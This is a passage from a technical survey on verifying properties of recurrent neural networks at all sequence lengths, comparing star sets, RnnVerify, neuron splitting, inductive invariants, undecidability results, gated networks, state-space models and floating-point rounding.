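| N8,0 | 64 | 364 | 14 | 11 |

Star sets proved 1,666 queries on these networks, and RnnVerify proved 968. The paper's text gives 1,241 for RnnVerify and an advantage of about 35% for star sets, but the detailed results add up to 968, so the advantage is about 72%. The gain is largest on N8,0, as one would expect if the linear template is weak because it ignores relations between neurons.

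Full relaxation proved 1,252 queries, still more than RnnVerify, and took less than half a second on average for each of these networks even at T = 20.

On N2,2, however, RnnVerify verified all 25 vectors at T = 20, while the star method verified only 9. This can happen even if both tools are correct. RnnVerify bounds the hidden state loosely but has Marabou analyze the five layers after it exactly. The star method describes the hidden state more precisely but then approximates up to 160 further ReLUs.

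Speed also depends on the network. On N4,0 with T = 19, star sets were more than 2,000 times faster than RnnVerify. On N4,4, their average time rose from 0.07 seconds at T = 5 to 509 seconds at T = 20, growing by 40 to 50% with each of the last few steps. RnnVerify never averaged more than 24 seconds on that network.

Even where star sets are fast, they don't prove properties for all sequence lengths. A star for step 20 covers only step 20, and the method never checks whether the set is closed under further steps. With 40 inputs, each step adds 40 weights, so the exact star at step 20 has 800. RnnVerify's runs in this benchmark were also limited to T steps, although its type of bound can in principle cover every length.

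With the exact method, the number of stars and the running time can grow quickly as the horizon T increases. On the smaller network, one vector needed 3 stars at T = 5, 34 at T = 10, 377 at T = 15 and 4,181 at T = 20, and the time rose from 0.05 to 378 seconds. The star counts are Fibonacci numbers, which grow by a factor of about 1.6 per step. At that rate, T = 180 would take about 10^37 stars. Other vectors needed only one star at every horizon tested. On average, the exact method was still about ten times faster than RNSVerify at T = 20.

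### Are RnnVerify's proofs correct?

Results from the exact star method also cast doubt on the original evaluation. On the smaller network, where RnnVerify had returned UNSAT for every query, Tran and colleagues found that 12 of the 25 vectors are not robust at T = 20. When they raised the permitted change in each input from 0.01 to 1, RnnVerify still classified the network as robust for all 25.

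Part of the conflict may come from a difference in the properties checked. Tran and colleagues require the top speaker to stay the same, so any of the other 19 speakers can supply a counterexample. In the one they illustrate, speaker 10 overtakes speaker 1, but they don't say whether speaker 10 was the runner-up. If it wasn't, both results could be right. RNSVerify, an exact method, had also returned UNSAT for every query on this network, which supports this explanation unless a mistake in writing the queries affected both tools.

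The result with a change of 1 is harder to explain away, because changes a hundred times larger should let at least one runner-up win. Jacoby and colleagues noticed numerical instability in the MILP solver or the verifier and blamed it for a few cases where a longer horizon had more proofs than a shorter one. Those cases are weak evidence of an error, because each query concerns only the scores at step T. A network can therefore be vulnerable at step 10 and robust at step 15, and the exact star method found a vector for which this is true.

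One could settle most of this by running the smaller network on each counterexample and comparing the top speaker's score with the runner-up's. Until someone does, the 1,919 proofs and the result at T = 180, which comes from the disputed network, are best treated as provisional. A software error would not affect the induction argument itself, and Marabou's newer certificates could guard against such errors in the step checks.

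### Longer sequences and selective splitting

More recent experiments use larger recurrent layers and longer sequences, but prove robustness only for a fixed sequence length. Lin and Hong tested layers of 16 to 128 neurons on CIFAR-10 images turned into sequences of 8 to 32 steps, and on the pen strokes of handwritten digits, with 30 to 45 steps.

Lin and Hong start from POPQORN, which replaces each activation function with linear upper and lower bounds and carries these through the sequence. These bounds are loose for a ReLU whose input can have either sign. When the proof fails, they pick one such neuron at one time step, consider the cases of input at least 0 and input at most 0 separately, and recompute all later bounds.

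In the worked example, the correct class scores at least 0.18 and a rival at most 0.21, so the proof fails. Splitting a neuron at the first step creates two cases. The correct class's lower bound is 0.23 against the rival's upper bound of 0.19 in one case, and 0.27 against 0.17 in the other, which proves the property.

The method ranks neurons by their estimated influence on the correct class's score, keeps the top five and splits the earliest ones first, because an early error affects the most steps. It makes at most 31 splits.

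To measure the benefit of splitting, the researchers raised the permitted change in the input from 0.005 in steps of 0.001 until the basic method failed, then tried splitting at that value. The table shows the number of failures that splitting fixed in the ReLU networks, using the first 50 samples of each dataset.

| Benchmark | Steps | 16 neurons | 32 neurons | 64 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
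| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 24 of 43 | 33 of 47 | 32 of 50 |
| CIFAR-10 | 32 | 18 of 50 | 17 of 50 | 12 of 50 |
| Pen strokes | 30 | 20 of 50 | 24 of 50 | 10 of 50 |
| Pen strokes | 45 | 5 of 50 | 11 of 50 | 3 of 50 |

Splitting helps less on longer sequences. A layer of 64 neurons has 2,880 ReLUs over 45 steps, so removing the error from a handful of them leaves most of the error in place. A repaired sample may also have gained little, since the test only requires a proof at the first value where the basic method failed.

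Sequence length therefore hurts the two approaches in different ways. Zhang and Xu, like Tran and colleagues, attribute the inconclusive answers of invariant methods to accumulating errors. This explanation fits step-by-step propagation better than induction, where the looseness comes from the template. For the neuron that keeps half of its value, interval propagation is exact but the linear template is loose. Propagation loses this advantage when errors pass from step to step, as in Lin and Hong's networks.

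Nobody seems to have compared the two approaches on these longer benchmarks. Lin and Hong did not run RnnVerify, and the success rates are not comparable because they limit the total size of the change to each step's input, whereas the speaker benchmark limits the change to each input value separately.

Other recent work focuses on better approximations or on new kinds of network. *Tighter Truncated Rectangular Prism Approximation for RNN Robustness Verification* (2025) tightens the bounds on products of neuron values, which occur in gated recurrent networks such as LSTMs. *StarV*, by Tran, Choi and colleagues, extends star sets to LSTMs and to GRUs, another gated design, but its tests of these networks use sequences of only two steps. Lin and Hong's LSTM tests go up to seven steps, where splitting repaired between 8 and 15 of 50 failures.

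### Untested conditions

The largest recurrent layer in the published experiments on linear-in-time bounds has eight neurons, and RnnVerify proved 13% of the queries on that network. Speech systems in practical use have far larger layers. Exact methods have not scaled further. One of Zhang and Xu's examples has ten hidden neurons and covers five steps.

No experiment has used linear-in-time bounds to prove a property of a trained network at every length. The speaker queries go up to T = 20, except for the one at T = 180. The Cart Pole proofs are the closest result for a trained RNN, but they use a different method and their verdicts need rechecking.

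The speaker benchmark also repeats one input vector at every step, which favors the linear template because a neuron that adds up a constant input grows linearly. If the toy network receives 1 at every step, give or take 0.01, its total after 19 steps can reach 19.19, and a slope of 1.01 gives exactly that bound. If the inputs alternate between 1 and -1 with the same tolerance, the total never exceeds 1.19 in 19 steps. The template's bound is still 19.19, because the first input alone can raise the total to 1.01 and so requires a slope of 1.01. Real speech rises and falls from step to step, so results on constant vectors may overstate how well the template would do on recordings.

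The changes to the input are also unrealistic, but in a way that makes the proof harder. Every benchmark described here lets an adversary alter each step independently, whereas background noise at one moment usually resembles the noise just before it. Lin and Hong say they did not test such correlated noise. A proof against independent changes also covers correlated changes of the same size, but verification may fail on a network that only an implausible sequence of changes could fool.

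## Properties that resist inductive proof

RnnVerify left 931 speaker queries undecided because it found no bounds tight enough. Better invariants may settle some of these, as they do in other cases. A curved bound handles a value that grows faster than linearly, and an extra condition made it possible to prove a true property on which k-induction had failed for every k. Other failures have causes that a better invariant removes only partly or not at all.

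| Cause of failure | Would a better invariant remove it? |
|---|---|
| The property depends on a relation between neurons | Yes, but the search for it is harder |
| The property says "eventually" | Not by itself |
| No algorithm can decide every case | No, although particular cases may be easy |
| Gates multiply values | Partly, since the step check must also handle products |
| The computer rounds its results | Yes for networks whose past values fade, only for a limited time if they accumulate |

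### Relations between neurons

Suppose two neurons add up the same input, which lies between 0 and 1:

h_t = ReLU(h_(t-1) + x_t), g_t = ReLU(g_(t-1) + x_t).

The property h - g ≤ 0.5 holds at every step because both neurons start at 0 and always have the same value.

The linear template cannot prove the property beyond the first step. Inputs of 1 force the upper slope for h to be at least 1, and inputs of 0 force the lower slope for g to be at most 0. At step t the bounds therefore allow h to store t-1 while g stores 0. The property check is SAT from t = 2 onward, and the permitted gap grows with t. Better slopes or added constants don't help, since any valid separate bounds on h and g allow h to be at its highest while g is at its lowest.

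The relation h = g is inductive, because adding the same input to equal stored values and applying ReLU keeps them equal. The property h - g ≤ 0.5 also passes the step check on its own, because ReLU never moves two numbers further apart. Ordinary induction on this property would therefore have succeeded, and the only obstacle is the choice of template.

Two trained neurons rarely have identical weights. If g receives 0.99x instead of x, the equality is false, but the bound

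m_h - m_g ≤ 0.01(t-1)

is inductive, where m_h and m_g are the two stored values. It proves the claim for 50 steps, and at step 51 inputs of 1 violate it. Linear growth with time is thus a useful template for differences between neurons too.

Nobody knows in advance which neurons to compare. Octagon constraints on a layer of 128 neurons, the largest that Lin and Hong tested, would require 32,768 step checks, compared with 256 for separate bounds. If g received 2x, octagons also could not express the right relation, g = 2h, because it has a coefficient other than 1 or -1.

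A compromise that needs less computation comes from verifiers for fixed-length sequences. *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ryou, Chen and colleagues, 2020) builds on DeepPoly, a domain that gives each neuron an interval and one lower and one upper linear bound in terms of earlier neurons. The number of bounds grows in proportion to the number of neurons. An inductive invariant could have the same form if the neurons in a layer were put in a fixed order and each was bounded in terms of those before it. Eight neurons would need 32 bounds, but with up to 56 coefficients to find.

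An experiment by Ryou and colleagues suggests how much relations can matter. They verified a speech classifier together with the steps that turn sound into network inputs. When they replaced the relational bounds on two of these steps with plain intervals, the share of recordings they could prove robust fell from 86% to 61%, and from 70% to 20% when they allowed louder noise. These steps come before the recurrent layer, so the figures don't measure the effect of relations between hidden neurons.

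### Proving "always" and "eventually"

Hosseini and colleagues compare three methods on different forms of property. The table gives their results for "always" and "eventually" properties. A "yes" means the method can settle some, but not necessarily all, properties of that form.

| Method | Prove "always" | Refute "always" | Prove "eventually" | Refute "eventually" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search to a fixed depth | no | yes | yes | no |
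| Search for a loop | no | no | no | yes |
| Inductive invariant | yes | no | no | yes |

An invariant may include unreachable states, so a bad state inside it doesn't refute an "always" property. Refuting an "eventually" property requires an invariant in which no state meets the goal, because then no run can reach the goal.

This kind of refutation requires more than necessary. If the toy network's inputs lie between -3 and 3, the claim that its output eventually reaches 20 is false, because inputs of 0 keep it at 0 forever. No invariant can show this, since other inputs do take the output to 20 and every invariant contains all reachable states. A loop in which the network is at 0, receives 0, and is at 0 again is enough, because repeating it gives an infinite run that never reaches 20.

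Searching for a loop can fail to refute a false claim that a neuron eventually reaches some value. Suppose the neuron that keeps half of its old value always receives an input of 3. Its values are 3, 4.5, 5.25 and so on, so the claim that it eventually reaches 6 is false, but the search finds no loop because no value ever repeats. The invariant h < 6 refutes the claim immediately.

Proving that a run eventually meets a goal requires showing that it makes progress. An invariant doesn't show this, because a run could satisfy it while staying in one state forever. A measure that can't fall below 0, like the ranking functions mentioned for the docking spacecraft, does show it if the measure drops by at least a fixed amount at every step until the run meets the goal. If the toy network's inputs lie between 1 and 3, the measure 20 - h drops by at least 1 per step while h is below 20, so the output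 reaches 20 within 20 steps. A feed-forward verifier can check the drop with a query about one step. The drop needs a fixed minimum because a measure can otherwise fall at every step without ever reaching 0, as 6 - h does for the neuron that approaches 6.

The "no" for invariants in the table applies to conditions on the state alone. The bounds in linear-in-time proofs also contain the step number, which can be enough to prove an "eventually" property. For example, with inputs between 1 and 3, the lower bound h_t ≥ t is inductive at every length and implies that the output is at least 20 by step 20. This proves that the output eventually reaches 20 by proving that it does so by a fixed deadline, which is a safety property. The method fails when no single deadline covers all runs, just as k-induction fails for liveness.

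As printed, Hosseini and colleagues' loop search can report a loop where none exists. For each step, it computes the set of states that runs can occupy without having met the goal, and it reports a loop when the sets for two different steps overlap, even if the overlap comes from different runs. Suppose a neuron starts anywhere between 5 and 10 and loses 1 per step until it reaches 0. After one step it lies between 4 and 9, which overlaps the starting range, so the search reports that "the neuron eventually reaches 0" is false, although the neuron reaches 0 within ten steps. A correct search must require a single run to visit the same state twice, which a MILP can express.

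The experiment with "eventually" used three recurrent controllers that had to swing a pendulum upright from an uncertain starting position. The claim was that the pendulum's free end eventually reaches a given height. Searching up to 20 steps proved the claim in some cases, and the loop search refuted it in others. Interval bounds alone settled none. For the controller with two layers of ten neurons, the checks for the three greatest heights exceeded the limit of 10,000 seconds. If the code follows the printed algorithm, the refutations need rechecking, because an uncertain starting position can produce a false loop.

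### Why no method can always succeed

Hosseini and colleagues prove that no algorithm can decide every temporal-logic property of every system controlled by recurrent networks. Their proof relies on *On the Computational Power of Neural Nets* (Siegelmann and Sontag, 1992), which showed that recurrent networks with rational weights can simulate every Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer.

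A Turing machine needs unlimited memory, and a fixed number of neurons can provide it because one real number can have any number of digits. In a decimal version of this idea, the digits 1 and 3 represent the two stack symbols, so the stack 3, 1, 1 is stored as the fraction q = 0.311.

- To push a 1, compute q/10 + 0.1, which gives 0.1311.
- To read the top symbol, compute 10q - 2 and clip the result to the range from 0 to 1. This gives 1 for 0.311 and 0 for 0.1311.
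- To pop the top symbol, multiply q by 10 and subtract the top digit.

Clipping takes two ReLUs, since clip(z) = ReLU(z) - ReLU(z-1). Two stacks can replace a Turing machine's tape, and *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) notes that the number of neurons grows only in proportion to the size of the machine. Chen, Gilroy and colleagues (2017) state in *Recurrent Neural Networks as Weighted Language Recognizers* that 886 hidden neurons are enough to simulate any Turing machine, at one machine step per time step.

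The undecidability proof then goes as follows.

1. Take any Turing machine with an empty input. No algorithm can decide for every such machine whether it eventually halts.
2. Build an RNN with an output that is 1 at the step when the machine halts and 0 at all other steps. Chen and colleagues show how to do this with ReLUs.
3. Use the RNN as the controller of an environment that simply copies the controller's action into its next state.
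4. The property "the first action value eventually exceeds 0.5" is now true exactly when the machine halts, so an algorithm that decided all such properties would also decide halting.

For step 2, the appendix by Hosseini and colleagues cites Chen and colleagues' theorem about the most probable string, but the step requires their separate result about the halting output. With that change, the proof works. It also covers "always" properties, since "the value never exceeds 0.5" is true exactly when the machine runs forever.

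Some true safety properties of these networks cannot be proved by any invariant made of linear inequalities with rational coefficients. If all of them could, an algorithm could decide halting, which is impossible, by running two searches in parallel. One search would run the network until it found a violation, while the other would test every possible set of inequalities in turn, and one of them would eventually succeed. The same argument applies to any richer template whose checks an algorithm can decide. The set of all reachable states is always an invariant, but in these cases no formula in the template describes it or any other sufficient invariant.

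Bollig gives a different proof that applies even when hidden values are bounded. It uses probabilistic automata, machines that move at random between finitely many states, with odds that depend on the letter they read. A ReLU network can store the probability of each state, so its hidden values always lie between 0 and 1. No algorithm can decide for every such network whether some input string makes the output reach a given threshold. Testing strings one at a time can't rule out such a string, because there are infinitely many to test.

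Undecidability rules out a single method that works for all networks. It doesn't prevent a proof for a particular network, as the toy network shows, or even for a whole class of networks. The spectral-radius condition, for example, guarantees constant ceilings for every layer that meets it. The networks in the undecidability proofs have weights chosen to simulate a machine, and nothing in training favors such weights. But when a search fails on a trained network, we can't tell from the failure alone whether the proof is impossible in the chosen template or merely hard to find.

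### Bounded activations

Many recurrent networks use tanh, which returns values between -1 and 1, or the sigmoid function, which returns values between 0 and 1. These ranges give a constant bound on every hidden neuron at every length without any search, but the bound is often too weak to prove anything useful.

A neuron with h_t = tanh(0.5 h_(t-1) + x_t) and inputs between -0.1 and 0.1 has a free bound of 1, but it never exceeds about 0.195. A better invariant removes the obstacle here. A ceiling of 0.2 is inductive, because 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.2 and tanh never increases a positive number. Applying the step repeatedly to the free bound, as in the forward-image test, also gives valid ceilings of 0.54, then 0.35, then 0.27.

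Curved activation functions make exact checking harder. For ReLU networks, an algorithm can decide any query in the specification logic that Bollig uses. He shows that if networks may also use sigmoid, tanh and a logarithmic version of ReLU, deciding the whole logic is equivalent to Tarski's exponential function problem, which he lists as open.

### Gates that multiply values

Long short-term memory networks (LSTMs) and gated recurrent units (GRUs) use gates, values between 0 and 1 that control how much of the old state to keep. A GRU computes

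h_t = (1 - z_t) h_(t-1) + z_t c_t,

where z_t is the gate and c_t is a candidate value between -1 and 1. The new value is a weighted average of two numbers in that range, so it stays in the range at every length, as *Lightweight Gated Recurrent Unit Variants for Real-Time Channel Prediction* (2026) proves by induction.

An LSTM also stores a cell state, which equals one gate times its old value plus another gate times a candidate between -1 and 1. The cell state can grow by almost 1 per step if its gates are nearly open, so the linear-in-time bound "at most t in size" is inductive for every LSTM whose cell state starts at 0. A constant ceiling follows if the gate on the old value never exceeds some ρ below 1. *The Cost of Long Memory* (2026) states the general rule that if each step adds at most V, the ceiling is V/(1-ρ). With bounded inputs, an LSTM always has such a ρ, but it can be very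 close to 1. If the sum going into the gate's sigmoid can reach 5, then ρ is about 0.993 and the ceiling is about 149. This ceiling doesn't usefully tighten the bound on the LSTM's output, which depends on the tanh of the cell state, because tanh(149) is practically 1.

Tighter invariants need a step check that handles the products. A product of two unknowns isn't linear, so the exact MILP encoding for ReLU networks doesn't apply. Prover, the tool of Ryou and colleagues, instead encloses each product between two planes. To find a lower plane for sigmoid(x) × tanh(y), with x and y in known intervals, it does the following:

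1. Sample 100 points from the rectangle of possible values of x and y.
2. Use a linear program to find the plane that lies below the function at all the sampled points with the smallest total gap.
3. Find the point in the whole rectangle where the plane rises furthest above the function. This can only be a corner or a point where a derivative vanishes, so solving a few equations is enough.
4. Lower the plane by that amount, which makes it a valid bound everywhere.

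The tightest plane for each product doesn't always give the best overall proof. Prover therefore computes four more planes by sampling from triangular parts of the rectangle, then uses gradient descent to adjust a weighted average of the five to suit the property being proved. Any such average is still a valid bound.

Prover's success depended much more on sequence length than on layer size for LSTMs that read an image of a handwritten digit in slices. Prover proved robustness for 91% of images with 4 slices and 32 hidden neurons, 95% with 4 slices and 128 neurons, and only 63% with 7 slices and 32 neurons.

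Ryou and colleagues used their bounding planes only for sequences of fixed length. In an induction proof, the candidate invariant would supply the intervals for the stored values, and the planes would bound the result of one step to check whether it stays inside the invariant. The planes' errors would not accumulate, because each check uses them only once. Newer verifiers that accept general nonlinear functions could run the same check directly.

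### Recent proofs for all lengths

In 2025 and 2026, several researchers proved results that hold at every sequence length for gated networks and state-space models. They derived these results by hand from the form of the update, without searching for an invariant. A state-space model updates its hidden state by a rule that is linear in that state. In a selective model such as Mamba, the rule's coefficients depend on the input, so they act as gates.

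Humphries and Midgley (2026), in *A Log-Timescale Perturbation Bound for Selective State Space Models*, study a version of Mamba in which each hidden value follows the rule

h_t = a_t h_(t-1) + (1 - a_t) q_t,

where a_t lies between 0 and 1 and both a_t and q_t depend on the input. If q_t never exceeds M in size and the hidden value starts within that limit, it stays there forever. A normalisation step at the start of each block keeps its values bounded, so M exists for every possible input. The proof assistant Isabelle/HOL confirmed the inductive proof, while ordinary Python code computes M for a trained model.

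Robustness is harder to prove because it compares two runs, one on the original input and one on a changed input. As with the neurons h and g, separate bounds are too weak. They allow one run to be at M and the other at -M, so they can't show that a small change in the input has a small effect.

Humphries and Midgley bound the gap between the runs directly. At each step, the model computes a timescale, which determines a_t. If the two runs' timescales differ by at most 10% and their q_t values are equal, the gap never exceeds 0.2M, whereas bounding each run separately gives 2M. Each step multiplies the old gap by a_t, and the difference in timescales adds at most (1 - a_t) × 0.2M, so a gap of at most 0.2M stays within that limit. An earlier bound grew with the length of the sequence unless the timescale had a positive minimum, and for one trained model the minimum Humphries and Midgley could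 guarantee was about 10^-21.

For small changes, this ceiling is within a factor of about 2 of the best possible for one hidden value. But for whole blocks of two small models trained on financial data, the bounds are more than 100,000 times larger than the changes that attacks could find. Much of this looseness probably comes from covering every possible input to the block and from combining many values, since the ceiling for a single value is nearly tight. The proof covers all sequence lengths, but its bounds are too loose to certify a typical decision.

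*Lur'e-Postnikov Stability Analysis of Closed-Loop Control Systems* (2025) gives conditions under which a control loop containing a GRU settles toward a fixed state from any starting point. The conditions can be written as matrix inequalities and checked with a standard solver. They establish eventual stability, not arbitrary limits on the output. *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (2026) computes exact ranges only for state-space models whose coefficients don't depend on the input, and its examples have 64 steps. Models with gates would require looser approximations.

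### Rounding over long runs

A property proved over the real numbers can fail under rounding if the run is long enough. When every input to the toy network is 1, the bound h_t ≥ t proves that the total eventually reaches 20 million over the real numbers. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, the total stops at 16,777,216 because the format cannot represent the next whole number and the sum rounds back down.

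The earlier bound m_t ≤ 3.01(t-1) has a slack of 0.01 per step, which is sure to cover the rounding error for only about 87,000 steps. In 32-bit arithmetic, the error of one addition is at most about 0.008 while the total is below 262,144, but it can reach 0.016 above that. A controller that acts ten times a second gets there in less than two and a half hours. A larger slope only postpones the problem, because the largest possible error grows in proportion to the total. With the worst rounding at every step, the neuron behaves like one that slightly amplifies its old value, and no slope works for sequences of every length.

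Rounding errors fade along with past values. For the neuron that keeps half of its old value, a ceiling of 6.01 limits the next value to 6.005 before rounding. That leaves room for an error of 0.005, and the actual rounding error near 6 is less than a millionth, so the proof holds at every sequence length on a real computer.

Rounding also changes what is decidable. In *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models*, Alsmann and Lange (2025) ask whether any input sequence can lead a state-space model to a given output. No algorithm can decide this for all models if the numbers have unlimited precision, or even if the number of digits grows with the logarithm of the sequence length. With a fixed number of bits, an algorithm exists because the model has finitely many states, which is also why k-induction with distinct states is complete for finite systems. A proof up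 to a long enough horizon would therefore cover all lengths. But eight hidden values of 32 bits each have 2^256 possible combinations, so that horizon can be far too long for any method that follows the run step by step.
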